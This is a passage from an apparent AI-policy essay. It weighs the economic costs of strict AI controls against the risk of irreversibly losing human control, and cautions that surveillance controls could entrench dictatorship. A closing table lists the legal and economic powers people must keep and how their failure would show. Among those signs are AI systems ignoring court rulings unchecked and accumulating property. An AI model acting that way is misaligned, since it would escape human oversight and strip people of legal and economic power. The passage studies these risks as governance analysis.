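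If strict AI controls cut growth from 3 to 2 per cent a year for twenty years, the economy would end up about 18 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been, and some people would die before new medicines arrived. These losses are serious, and repealing the controls would not undo the deaths. But voters could still repeal them and let growth recover, an option nobody would have after an irreversible loss of human control to AI. When the evidence is unclear, this is a reason to accept some restrictions that may prove unnecessary rather than take an avoidable risk of losing control permanently.

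The exception is a control that could itself become permanent. A government that used AI to monitor everyone's computers and police its opponents might be able to prevent voters from ever removing it. Humans would still be in control, but most would have lost their say in government and perhaps the security of their property. A policy that cut the yearly chance of losing control to AI by 0.1 percentage points but raised the chance of permanent dictatorship by 0.2 points would not be worth adopting.

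Controls on AI are safer if they expire unless legislators renew them, if courts independent of the regulator hear appeals, and if they apply to as few people as possible. Requiring a licence to train the largest AI systems would affect a handful of companies, whereas monitoring every computer would affect everyone and give officials much more power over voters. Licensing only the largest systems would miss some dangerous ones, especially if smaller systems became powerful enough to cause a disaster, so legislators might have to widen the rule later.

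### What has to stay in human hands

People could lose the powers in this table while property registers, contracts and courts still looked normal, so the warning signs concern what those institutions can actually do.

| Condition | What people must keep | Which proposal supports it | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure ownership | The power to trace AI-held property, recover stolen goods and limit how much AI systems own | Fagan's ownership rules; law-following AI | More income goes to businesses with no known owner, or people's share of land and capital keeps falling |
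| Enforceable contracts | The power to cancel unfair terms and collect from AI systems and their owners | Salib and Goldstein's rights, with duties attached; Weil's liability and insurance rules | Court awards go unpaid, or people sign contracts that no human adviser can explain |
| Courts that settle disputes | The final say on what the law means, and enough force to carry out rulings | Law-following AI; the separation of powers that Goldstein and Salib defend | Judges approve AI decisions without checking them, or AI systems ignore a ruling and nobody can stop them |
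| Customers with their own money | Votes that decide taxes and benefits, and ownership that gives people an income | The redistribution that Goldstein and Salib expect from elected governments | Elections no longer change who receives income from AI, or people can't afford food and housing while output grows |
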